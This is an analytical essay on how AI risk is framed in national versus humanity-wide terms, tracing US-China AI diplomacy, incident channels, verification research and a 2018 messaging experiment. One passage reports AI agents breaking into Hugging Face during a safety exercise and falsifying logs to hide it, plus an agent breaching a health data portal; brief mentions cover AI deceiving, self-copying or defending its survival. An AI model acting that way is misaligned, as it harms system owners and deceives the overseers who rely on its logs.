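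"Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It argues that no state would tolerate a rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. States would sabotage any such project they saw, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres, and the paper argues that this prospect should discourage anyone from trying. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, compares this with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would attack because both would be destroyed.

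| Text | Source of the danger | Who is in danger | Remedy | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement | AI itself | Humanity, by implication | Make the risk a global priority | Governments and the public everywhere |
| International Dialogues statements | Misuse of AI and loss of control over it | Humanity | Safety spending, red lines, shutdown powers | Governments and AI developers in several countries |
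| "Situational Awareness" | Chiefly China, and also uncontrolled AI | The United States and the "free world" | Secure laboratories, an American project and a wide lead | American officials and the AI industry |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | A rival's bid for dominance, terrorists and uncontrolled AI | Each great power | Deterrence by sabotage, and keeping AI from terrorists | National security officials |

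The statements from the International Dialogues come closest of the four to what Sears hoped for. Scientists from rival powers agreed on the danger and on who was threatened, and neither group blamed the other's country. In securitization theory, this is a positive link between the two groups. But none of these scientists could commit a government, and Sears thought that the great powers would decide the outcome.

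Hendrycks and his co-authors also wanted restraint, but they sought it through each state's fear of its rivals. The illustrative game about two racing states shows how this could work. In that game, a lone racer takes 30 from its rival, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each state 100. Suppose sabotage ruins a lone racer's project four times out of five, while the chance of catastrophe stays the same. The lone racer's expected prize drops from 30 to 6. If the rival holds back, racing is then worth −14 and holding back is worth 0. If the rival races, racing is still worth −30 and holding back is worth −26. A state that counts only its own losses therefore does better to hold back in either case.

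The game leaves out the main objection to sabotage, which is that bombing a data centre could start a war. Sabotage also has to come in time, so each state must be able to tell how close its rival is to success. The 2025 strategy makes an attack on data centres part of its remedy, whereas Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give such an attack as an example of national securitization at its most dangerous.

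Hendrycks went from warning about extinction to proposing a doctrine of deterrence in less than two years, but he may not have changed his mind about the danger. Leicht thinks some safety advocates choose security language because Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product might agree to make a strategic capability safer. If so, the referent object in a text may reflect the audience its writers want to reach more than whose survival they care about.

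### The case against "Situational Awareness"

Gideon Futerman applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essay and found almost everything in it that Sears associated with failure. Aschenbrenner used the phrase "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times, by Futerman's count. Of his seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger that AI poses to the species, while three described a race with China. Futerman concluded that the essay made China the enemy and the United States the party to protect, with humanity as an afterthought. (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who read the essay in much the same way, thank Futerman for comments on their article, so the two readings are not fully independent.)

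Futerman's main objection was that Aschenbrenner's essay presented a race as something that was going to happen, and that influential people who believed this would help to bring it about. He also noted that the reasoning was circular. Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in AI development because national security required speed, but his case for treating AI as a matter of national security assumed that a pause was impossible.

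He also doubted that a country would use its lead to slow down. Officials who believe that national survival depends on supremacy have a reason to widen any lead. The Manhattan Project continued after it became clear that Germany would not build a bomb, and during the Cold War American officials worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist. A government project would also move decisions into secret meetings, where the scientists most worried about safety could lose their influence, as they did after 1945.

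If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, as Aschenbrenner assumes, a rival that saw it coming would have a strong reason to attack before it was finished. Futerman thought that this danger might make an agreement more attractive to both sides. He added that neither side would have to disarm first, because nobody yet has superintelligence, whereas in 1946 the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. This is partly right, but a government that believes it is ahead still has something to give up.

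The best reply to Futerman is that China may not restrain itself, whatever Americans say about humanity. In the illustrative game, a state persuaded to care about both populations still does better to race if it expects its rival to race. If an American president held back out of concern for humanity and China then took the lead, the president's restraint would have made neither the United States nor humanity safer. The reply holds even if China is not reckless, because its leaders may doubt American restraint as much as Americans doubt theirs.

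Governments answer to their own citizens, so an adviser who wants to influence a government has to explain what the nation would gain. Aschenbrenner could say that he described how governments behave and tried to get the safest result given that behavior. His advice to protect model weights might well have been worth following even if he was wrong about China.

This reply is a strong objection to a country stopping on its own, but a much weaker one to an agreement that both sides can check, which Aschenbrenner hardly considered as an alternative to winning. Officials can also accept the need to keep up with China without treating the contest as a fight for survival. A government can fund research and guard its laboratories as ordinary policy and still be able to negotiate.

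### Predictions that may fulfil themselves

Leicht's essay, written soon after "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared, questioned the assumption that national security agencies would inevitably take control of AI. He used "securitization" more loosely than the Copenhagen School, to mean any shift of decisions about AI from civilians and companies to the security services. Early in 2025 he saw little sign of such a shift in the United States. Military AI contracts were small, and when Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for data centres, he talked mostly about civilian uses. The Chinese government seemed to treat AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

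Leicht thought the prediction was spreading because several groups gained from it. Close ties to the defence department make an established AI company hard for a newcomer to challenge, and contractors want investors to expect military spending. Some people may say the government will step in when they only mean that AI will be very important. Others adapt their proposals to fit these predictions, and the more people do this, the more likely a securitized future becomes. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute only weeks before he wrote.

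He gave five reasons to resist securitization. Secrecy would shut out experts and voters. The change would be hard to reverse. It would also increase the risk of conflict and of unequal access to AI, weaken the competition that had put American companies ahead, and encourage developers to cut corners in a military race. He calls securitization irreversible, which is probably too strong, because détente and later court rulings on terrorism undid some emergency policies, though slowly.

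Events since then have gone partly the way he feared. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of another after officials judged it to have similar capabilities. These are security measures applied to commercial products. They don't prove the predictions were self-fulfilling, because the models had also become more capable, and officials might have acted anyway.

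In a related argument, a 2018 paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave distinguished the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of talking about one. People who believe that a rival is racing may neglect safety and avoid cooperation even if the belief is false. Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued more recently that there is little evidence of an all-out Chinese drive towards superintelligence, and that American rhetoric could help to create the race it describes. Whether he is right depends on what Chinese leaders intend, which outsiders can only estimate.

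Warnings about a threat to humanity can accompany talk of a race between nations without restraining it. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some safety organizations have used both the supposed race with China and "existential" risk to justify faster military adoption of unreliable systems. They contrast this with the early nuclear industry, where Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop formal limits on acceptable risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target at least a thousand times lower. Starr also thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide how much to accept.

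The history is useful because it shows that a country can take a rival seriously and still keep strict safety standards. Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they treat warnings about extinction mainly as a pretext. The scientists of the International Dialogues also invoked existential risk to argue for shutdown rules that would have slowed companies down.

Zweibelson's article shows that one writer can hold both positions. He wants the "Free World" to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most fields, and calls the contest existential for human civilization. He begins with a fictional war in 2030 in which American and Chinese systems destroy each other within hours and set humanity back to the seventeenth century, with neither side knowing who has won. This is an odd opening for an argument that one side must win, though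 he could answer that a world in which only China had such a system would be worse.

### What Chinese texts protect

In 2021, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng published the main study of AI securitization in China. He argued that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The message is persuasive because of memories of technological weakness, the Communist Party's concern for its own rule, and the rivalry with the United States. Zeng thought this could backfire, because language that motivates people at home can undermine some of China's aims for AI. For example, an official in Washington may take a speech meant for a Chinese provincial governor as proof of a race.

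Wasil and Durgin's collection of public statements, which runs to 2024, includes a Chinese technical standard for generative AI that told companies to watch for systems that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The main risks it listed included output that incites "the subversion of state power" or harms national security. It also told companies to suspend a user who entered three forbidden requests in a row or five in a day. The standard was therefore meant to protect both people and the political order, and it treated citizens as a threat to that order as well as treating systems that escape control as a threat to people.

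Chinese scientists were more likely to describe AI as a threat to humanity. The network security specialist Fang Binxing warned in 2020 that AI systems that defended their own survival could lead to disasters for humanity. Ya-Qin Zhang compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium. Yi Zeng, a researcher on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked why a future superintelligence should be kind to humans when humans are unkind to other forms of life.

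American texts in the same collection are divided in a similar way, with some exceptions. Four senators, including Mitt Romney, wrote in 2024 about harm to the American public from foreign adversaries and terrorists. Representative Don Beyer said that Congress must not ignore "the end of humanity" even at odds of one in a thousand.

Wasil and Durgin found that experts in the two countries shared an understanding of several specific dangers. However, they looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such concern is. It also covers only public statements. At most, it shows that a warning about a threat to humanity would not be new to either country. Chinese officials have since given the subject more attention, and the second version of a national AI safety framework, issued in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the dangers.

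### The letter and the essay of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would make it possible to slow development later, if AI began to improve itself faster than people could manage. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories did not ask for a pause.

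The signatories wrote that "society at large" might need the option to buy time, according to the text that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They also described every company and every country as being under pressure not to slow down alone. The referent object here is much closer to humanity than to the nation, and the source of danger is the competition itself, not an enemy country. One signatory, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, said more bluntly in a comment quoted by a Deseret News (2026) opinion piece that he feared a race that no nation would win, in which "we will all lose together".

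Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the employees' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, each side would race even if it were sure the other would stop. The signatories seem to think that many companies and countries would slow down if they were confident that others would too. The same is true of the states in the illustrative game once both count each other's losses. In that situation, both sides need tools for checking on each other more than another appeal to humanity, which would add little.

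Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has named both humanity and a group of nations as threatened, with the emphasis varying between texts. In a January 2026 essay, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI would "test who we are as a species". In May, Anthropic argued in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead, and presented the Chinese Communist Party as the government most able to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule.

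His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), combines the two. He wrote that failing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators permanent access to check their safety practices. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, although he recognized that compliance would be hard to verify (Mint, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*).

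According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also set the condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown. He therefore supported restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China could buy. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that AI endangers everyone but that the proposed solution requires China to stay behind.

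The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's slowdown plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from the governance of AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) took his side. Critics therefore objected both that Amodei's essay would hold China back and that it would help China win. His talk of humanity did not reassure the two audiences that mattered most, though this doesn't prove that a purely universal appeal would have done better.

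Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He says Amodei does not make clear which capabilities count, or how a small lead in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard adds that if AI might soon escape human control, it is strange to assume that the United States would control the systems it had raced to build. Amodei's plan to slow the leading companies while restricting China's chips is meant to address both dangers, but it can work only if the United States has a large enough lead to give up part of it for safety.

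Another objection concerns who is speaking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but does not think the industry should regulate itself. When Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limits on the pace of progress could protect a leading company from its competitors, whatever its chief executive intended. Hobson and Corry's worry about who speaks for humanity therefore applies to companies too.

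Some policy writers appeal to both national and shared interests. IFP, an American think tank, responded to the employees' letter with recommendations to Congress and the government. It wants data centres built in America, and wants the government to use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify compliance. An official who cares only about American interests could support all of this. Work on verification would also help more than a declaration about humanity, because it would give each government a reason to believe the other was holding back. But the data centres make the plan harder for Beijing to accept, because officials there would see a rival building as fast as it could while offering to discuss restraint.

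## What governments have agreed on AI, and in whose name

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and major military operations, and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They had not accepted any binding limit on the AI systems their companies may build.

Nothing in the table is a binding limit. A limit rules out something a government could otherwise do, and it is binding only if breaking it has legal consequences. In a declaration, governments state what they believe or intend. A channel lets them contact each other quickly, but each government still decides what to say.

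| Date | Step | Stated danger | In whose name | What the parties took on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, by 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the EU | Misuse of advanced AI and loss of control over it | People everywhere | To study the risks and meet again |
| November 2024 | Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | A machine deciding to use nuclear weapons | Nobody specified | To keep that decision in human hands |
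| February 2025 | Paris statement, signed by China but not by the United States or Britain | Unequal access, concentrated markets, energy use | "People and the planet" | Shared principles |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration, endorsed by both powers | Mainly unequal access to AI | People everywhere | Voluntary cooperation |
| May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi in Beijing | Misuse of powerful systems | "Human civilization", in China's account | To hold talks on AI |
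| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Uncontrolled AI agents and attacks by non-state groups | Americans, in the White House's account | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | AI starting major military operations by itself | Nobody specified | To keep a person involved, and to draw up "joint guardrails" |

### Statements for everyone

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Their stated reason for acting together was that many of the risks "are inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation" (quoted in Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). A government that cared only about its own citizens could accept that argument.

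Each signatory kept the right to make its own rules. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish *coordination*, in which governments state a common goal and pursue it separately, from *collaboration*, in which they work on it together. Their example of coordination is the ministerial statement from the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, which 27 countries and the EU signed but China did not. Their example of collaboration is the joint testing of AI models by American and British government institutes. Most of what the United States and China have both signed is coordination. One exception is an international scientific report on AI safety, published in interim form in May 2024, to which 30 countries contributed, including both.

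In February 2025 about sixty signatories, including China, endorsed a statement in Paris on inclusive and sustainable AI. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, but its stated reasons were that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The Bletchley and Paris texts were both written in the name of people everywhere, so the choice of referent object does not explain why the United States signed one and rejected the other. The obvious difference is that Trump had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit.

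The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one that July. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both texts left out military uses. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The following month Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The American government nevertheless endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. The declaration was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, so it contained little that the United States would object to.

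In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, opened a binding treaty on AI that the United States, Britain and the EU have signed. The treaty is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its parties may exempt activities that protect their national security. China has not joined, so the treaty doesn't restrain the rivalry between the United States and China, which most worries people who fear an AI race.

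### Two plans and a narrow promise

Biden and Xi discussed AI when they met in California in 2023, the first time an American and a Chinese president had done so. Officials from the two governments discussed it in Geneva in May 2024 but did not issue a joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which goes further than the published wording. Under that wording, either country could still use AI to detect an incoming missile or recommend a target, as long as a person made the final decision.

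Neither president had to trust the other very much to make this promise. Biden could distrust Xi about almost everything and still believe that Xi did not want a computer to start a nuclear war. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that Biden complained at the same meeting about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure.

In July 2025 the two governments published AI plans three days apart. The Trump administration called its plan *Winning the Race*, described technological dominance as a national security imperative and promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The Chinese government described AI as an international public good that could benefit humanity, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. This looks like a clear example of Sears's two competing narratives, with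 one power speaking for the nation and the other for humanity.

The practical difference was smaller. The American plan also included research on controlling AI systems and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could also protect people in other countries. China's universal language suited its own interests, because it has limited access to advanced chips and would gain from a principle that technology should be shared. The United States has the best chips and benefits if leaders may keep what they have.

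### From Beijing to Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should work together so that AI contributes to "the progress of human civilization" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The South China Morning Post (2026) reported a more specific motive, both countries' growing concern about the misuse of increasingly powerful systems. The introduction to DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the new channels "uncertain".

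Two months later, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened during a safety exercise, and the agents falsified logs to try to hide it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Because the agents came from an American company, Beijing could have presented the incidents as proof that American recklessness endangered everyone.

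The talks went ahead anyway, and in September China and the United States held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took a leading part in preparing the incident channel. Before Xi's state visit that month, Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled behavior by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, the Arabic news site Arab48 reported. So the discussion of rogue AI began in a negotiation that also covered tariffs, and it was much closer to risk management, or even ordinary bargaining, than to an emergency.

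On 23 September, the day Xi's visit began, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI as a danger to everyone, the Associated Press reported. On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, along with the incident channel. The next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

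The name was partly Trump's branding. He prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name is poor evidence that either government has accepted the warnings about human extinction.

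The American announcement also presented the agreement as a national achievement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) opens with "Delivering for Americans". The fact sheet also covers trade, so the White House may not have chosen the slogan with AI in mind. Still, it shows that a government can announce cooperation against a shared danger without asking its voters to think of themselves as part of humanity. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That phrase suggests more interest in developing AI than in restraining it.

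The day after the announcement, Trump made it clear that talking did not mean slowing down, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't apply to Chinese companies. It could still help the dialogue indirectly, because a government can't warn another about accidents its own companies have hidden from it.

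### From Washington to Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He told his audience to have no illusions about the countries' differences.

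Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. The new rules covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies could rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If both governments keep to it, the agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

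It is hard to say how much further the agreement goes. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments have not publicly explained which operations count as major or what a person would have to do to be "involved". An officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in some sense. Neither government has explained how it would know if the other broke the agreement. Global Times' account of the meeting includes Xi's general principle but not the military commitment that Bessent described.

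Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He joked that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, or when or how they would be established.

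Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may regard that meeting as the promised exchange. It lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, which left little time for technical work. If specialists met privately, their results are not public.

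### What an incident channel can do

The White House has not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in September. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

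An example with invented numbers shows why a warning might help in such a case. Suppose the hospital's government thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate, and that governments report 80% of real accidents and falsely report 20% of deliberate attacks as accidents. The victim should then put the chance of a deliberate attack at about 10% if it receives a report, and at about 63% if it doesn't.

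Silence is therefore more alarming when a channel exists, because people expect the other side to use it. The reports must also be hard to fake. If deliberate attackers always claimed an accident, a report would put the victim's estimate at about 35%, slightly worse than before. Even an honest government could unknowingly pass on a false account, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs.

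None of this requires concern for humanity. A government has good reason to want the warning even if it cares only about its own hospitals, and good reason to send it even if it cares only about avoiding retaliation. But each government needs a way to check what the other tells it.

### Why verification is easier to share

Rivals can share methods of checking claims more safely than they can share research that makes AI more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of AI safety research on which governments might cooperate, asking whether work in each would advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. They judged verification and shared protocols less risky than infrastructure and evaluations.

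| Area | What rivals would work on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware or security systems, or a partner hides a backdoor |
| Protocols | Agreed procedures, such as how to report an incident | Governments push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or computing clusters | A partner uses them to build more capable or harmful systems |
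| Evaluations | Tests of what an AI system can do | Methods for revealing dangerous abilities also help a partner to improve them |

The main advantage of verification is that inspectors can confirm a claim without learning much else. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular dataset, an inspector who confirms this learns only that the claim is true. If the inspector has to find out what data the developer used, they may learn how to build a similar model. Governments can also agree in advance on what an inspector may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of limited resolution.

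Joint research on capabilities gives each side what they are competing over. Some safety research has the same drawback. Evaluators once found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. They needed the technique to find out what a model could do, but anyone could then use it to improve a model's performance.

Verification has its own risks. A partner that helped to design a checking system could insert a hidden flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn how its owners protect it. Methods for verifying the use of computing hardware are also at an early stage, and mathematical proofs that a system meets a specification don't yet work for large language models. Even if verification research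 is easy to share, it may therefore take years before it can support a treaty.

The four ratings are the researchers' judgments, and no government has tested them in a negotiation. Bucknall and colleagues also compared the risks of cooperation without measuring its benefits, so cooperation in a safe area could still achieve little. This might happen with protocols if governments agreed only on procedures their companies already follow.

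The ratings help in judging Bessent's agenda. A common definition of an AI incident is a low-risk protocol, and the channel can't work well without one. Comparing general procedures for testing models before release also seems safe, but comparing the actual tests for cyberattack skills would be much more sensitive, because they could reveal what each government knows about attacking computer networks.

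The United States has shared safety technology with a rival out of self-interest before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons. The designs were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked.

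### Did the warnings come first?

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023, and governments met at Bletchley that November. Public warnings of a threat to humanity probably helped put catastrophic harm on the summit's agenda. The warnings continued through 2024 and 2025, but the American government moved away from international agreements on AI, so they were evidently not enough to keep it committed.

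The order of events in 2026 was different. Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks in May, before the break-in at Hugging Face, before employees of AI companies published their open letter in July and before Amodei published his essay on slowing down in September. None of these can have led to the talks. Earlier warnings and the growing power of the models may have contributed.

The incidents better explain what the talks produced. After a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's computers, Bessent named uncontrolled agents as a subject of discussion, and the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. The break-ins may not have led to the channel, since officials may have planned something like it in May. But if anything that summer changed anyone's mind, a specific accident seems more likely to have done so than general language about humanity. The break-ins showed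 officials a kind of failure that could happen in their own country and suggested a remedy.

Domestic politics may also explain why Trump accepted guardrails in November after resisting them in September. In between, his party lost ground in the midterm elections, in which voters from both parties showed their opposition to the unchecked growth of data centres. KJZZ also mentions technology outages in the United States that had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. A president under such pressure might well want to announce guardrails whether or not he believes AI threatens humanity. The announcement is also weak evidence of a change of policy because it had so little content.

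China's language changed much less. Its officials spoke of benefits to humanity in July 2025 and of human civilization in May 2026, so these appeals cannot easily explain why talks advanced when they did. The American position moved more, and the White House mostly described the results in national terms. If cooperation depended on both great powers adopting the humanity narrative, we would expect the opposite. Sears's defenders could answer that the cooperation is still too slight to count, as his theory predicts when one power keeps to the national narrative.

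### What neither side has given up

The United States and China have agreed mainly on dangers that both want to avoid. Neither government wants a machine to launch its nuclear weapons, criminals to use AI against its hospitals, or its own agents to start a crisis by accident. They can keep promises about these dangers without losing anything they value, much as the Security Council's permanent members could require every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists.

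The military agreement might require a greater sacrifice. Commanders could gain an advantage by letting AI act faster than people can, so requiring a person's approval could one day mean losing a battle. If the United States and China kept to that rule even when it put them at a disadvantage, they would be accepting a real limit. At present, though, generals have their own reasons to want control of their forces, and a rule about "major" military operations may leave plenty of room for autonomous weapons in smaller ones.

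The two countries have made no comparable agreement about who leads in AI or how fast it develops. In the interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two governments therefore agree on the definition of one threat, while each still presents the other as a separate threat. In securitization theory, these are positive and negative links, and Bessent's remarks contain both.

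Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most the United States and China can achieve given their relationship. He told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. Sears thought such an unstable distribution of power would favour the national narrative. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

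The American chip controls are binding, because officials can punish companies that break them. The Commerce Department tightened them three days before Trump met Xi to discuss shared risks, and Trump said afterwards that China should get only "older chips". The controls are national measures aimed at a rival, and Chinese officials had no part in writing them.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If they publish guardrails that forbid only what neither country wants to do, national interest will be enough to explain them. Guardrails that stopped both countries from building a system they expected to be useful, and that let inspectors check compliance, would be much harder to explain by national interest.

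## What experiments show about shared-threat messages

Historical cases rarely show whether an appeal to humanity changed anyone's mind, because the officials who heard it usually had other reasons to act. In an experiment, researchers choose at random who reads a message, so they can attribute differences in people's answers to it. The few experiments on AI suggest that a short appeal to common humanity does little to increase support for cooperation with China. Results from laboratory games about a shared disaster are more encouraging, but mainly when the players know the threshold that triggers the disaster.

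### Three messages about an AI arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most direct test in 2018 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University, and published the results in January 2019. The polling company YouGov supplied a sample of 2,000 American adults, weighted to resemble the population. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, as GovAI's *Appendix A* explains, which made it harder to pick out a result they liked afterwards.

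Everyone first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing else. The other three each read a short article, reproduced in GovAI's *Appendix B*:

- **Staying ahead.** The United States should invest much more to keep its lead, because China had begun a "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- **Risk of war.** Both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not control, and an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. Elon Musk called the competition the most likely cause of a third world war.
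- **Common humanity.** This article had the same paragraph about accidents, but it ended with Stephen Hawking. He warned that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" and said researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table leaves out respondents who were neutral or unsure.

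| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Staying ahead | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Support for cooperation was less than three percentage points higher among people who read the appeal to common humanity. Each group had about 500 people, so the margin of error on that difference is at least six points. The appeal may have had no effect, or a modest one that the survey was too small to detect. People who read the nationalist message were no more supportive of military investment than people who read no message.

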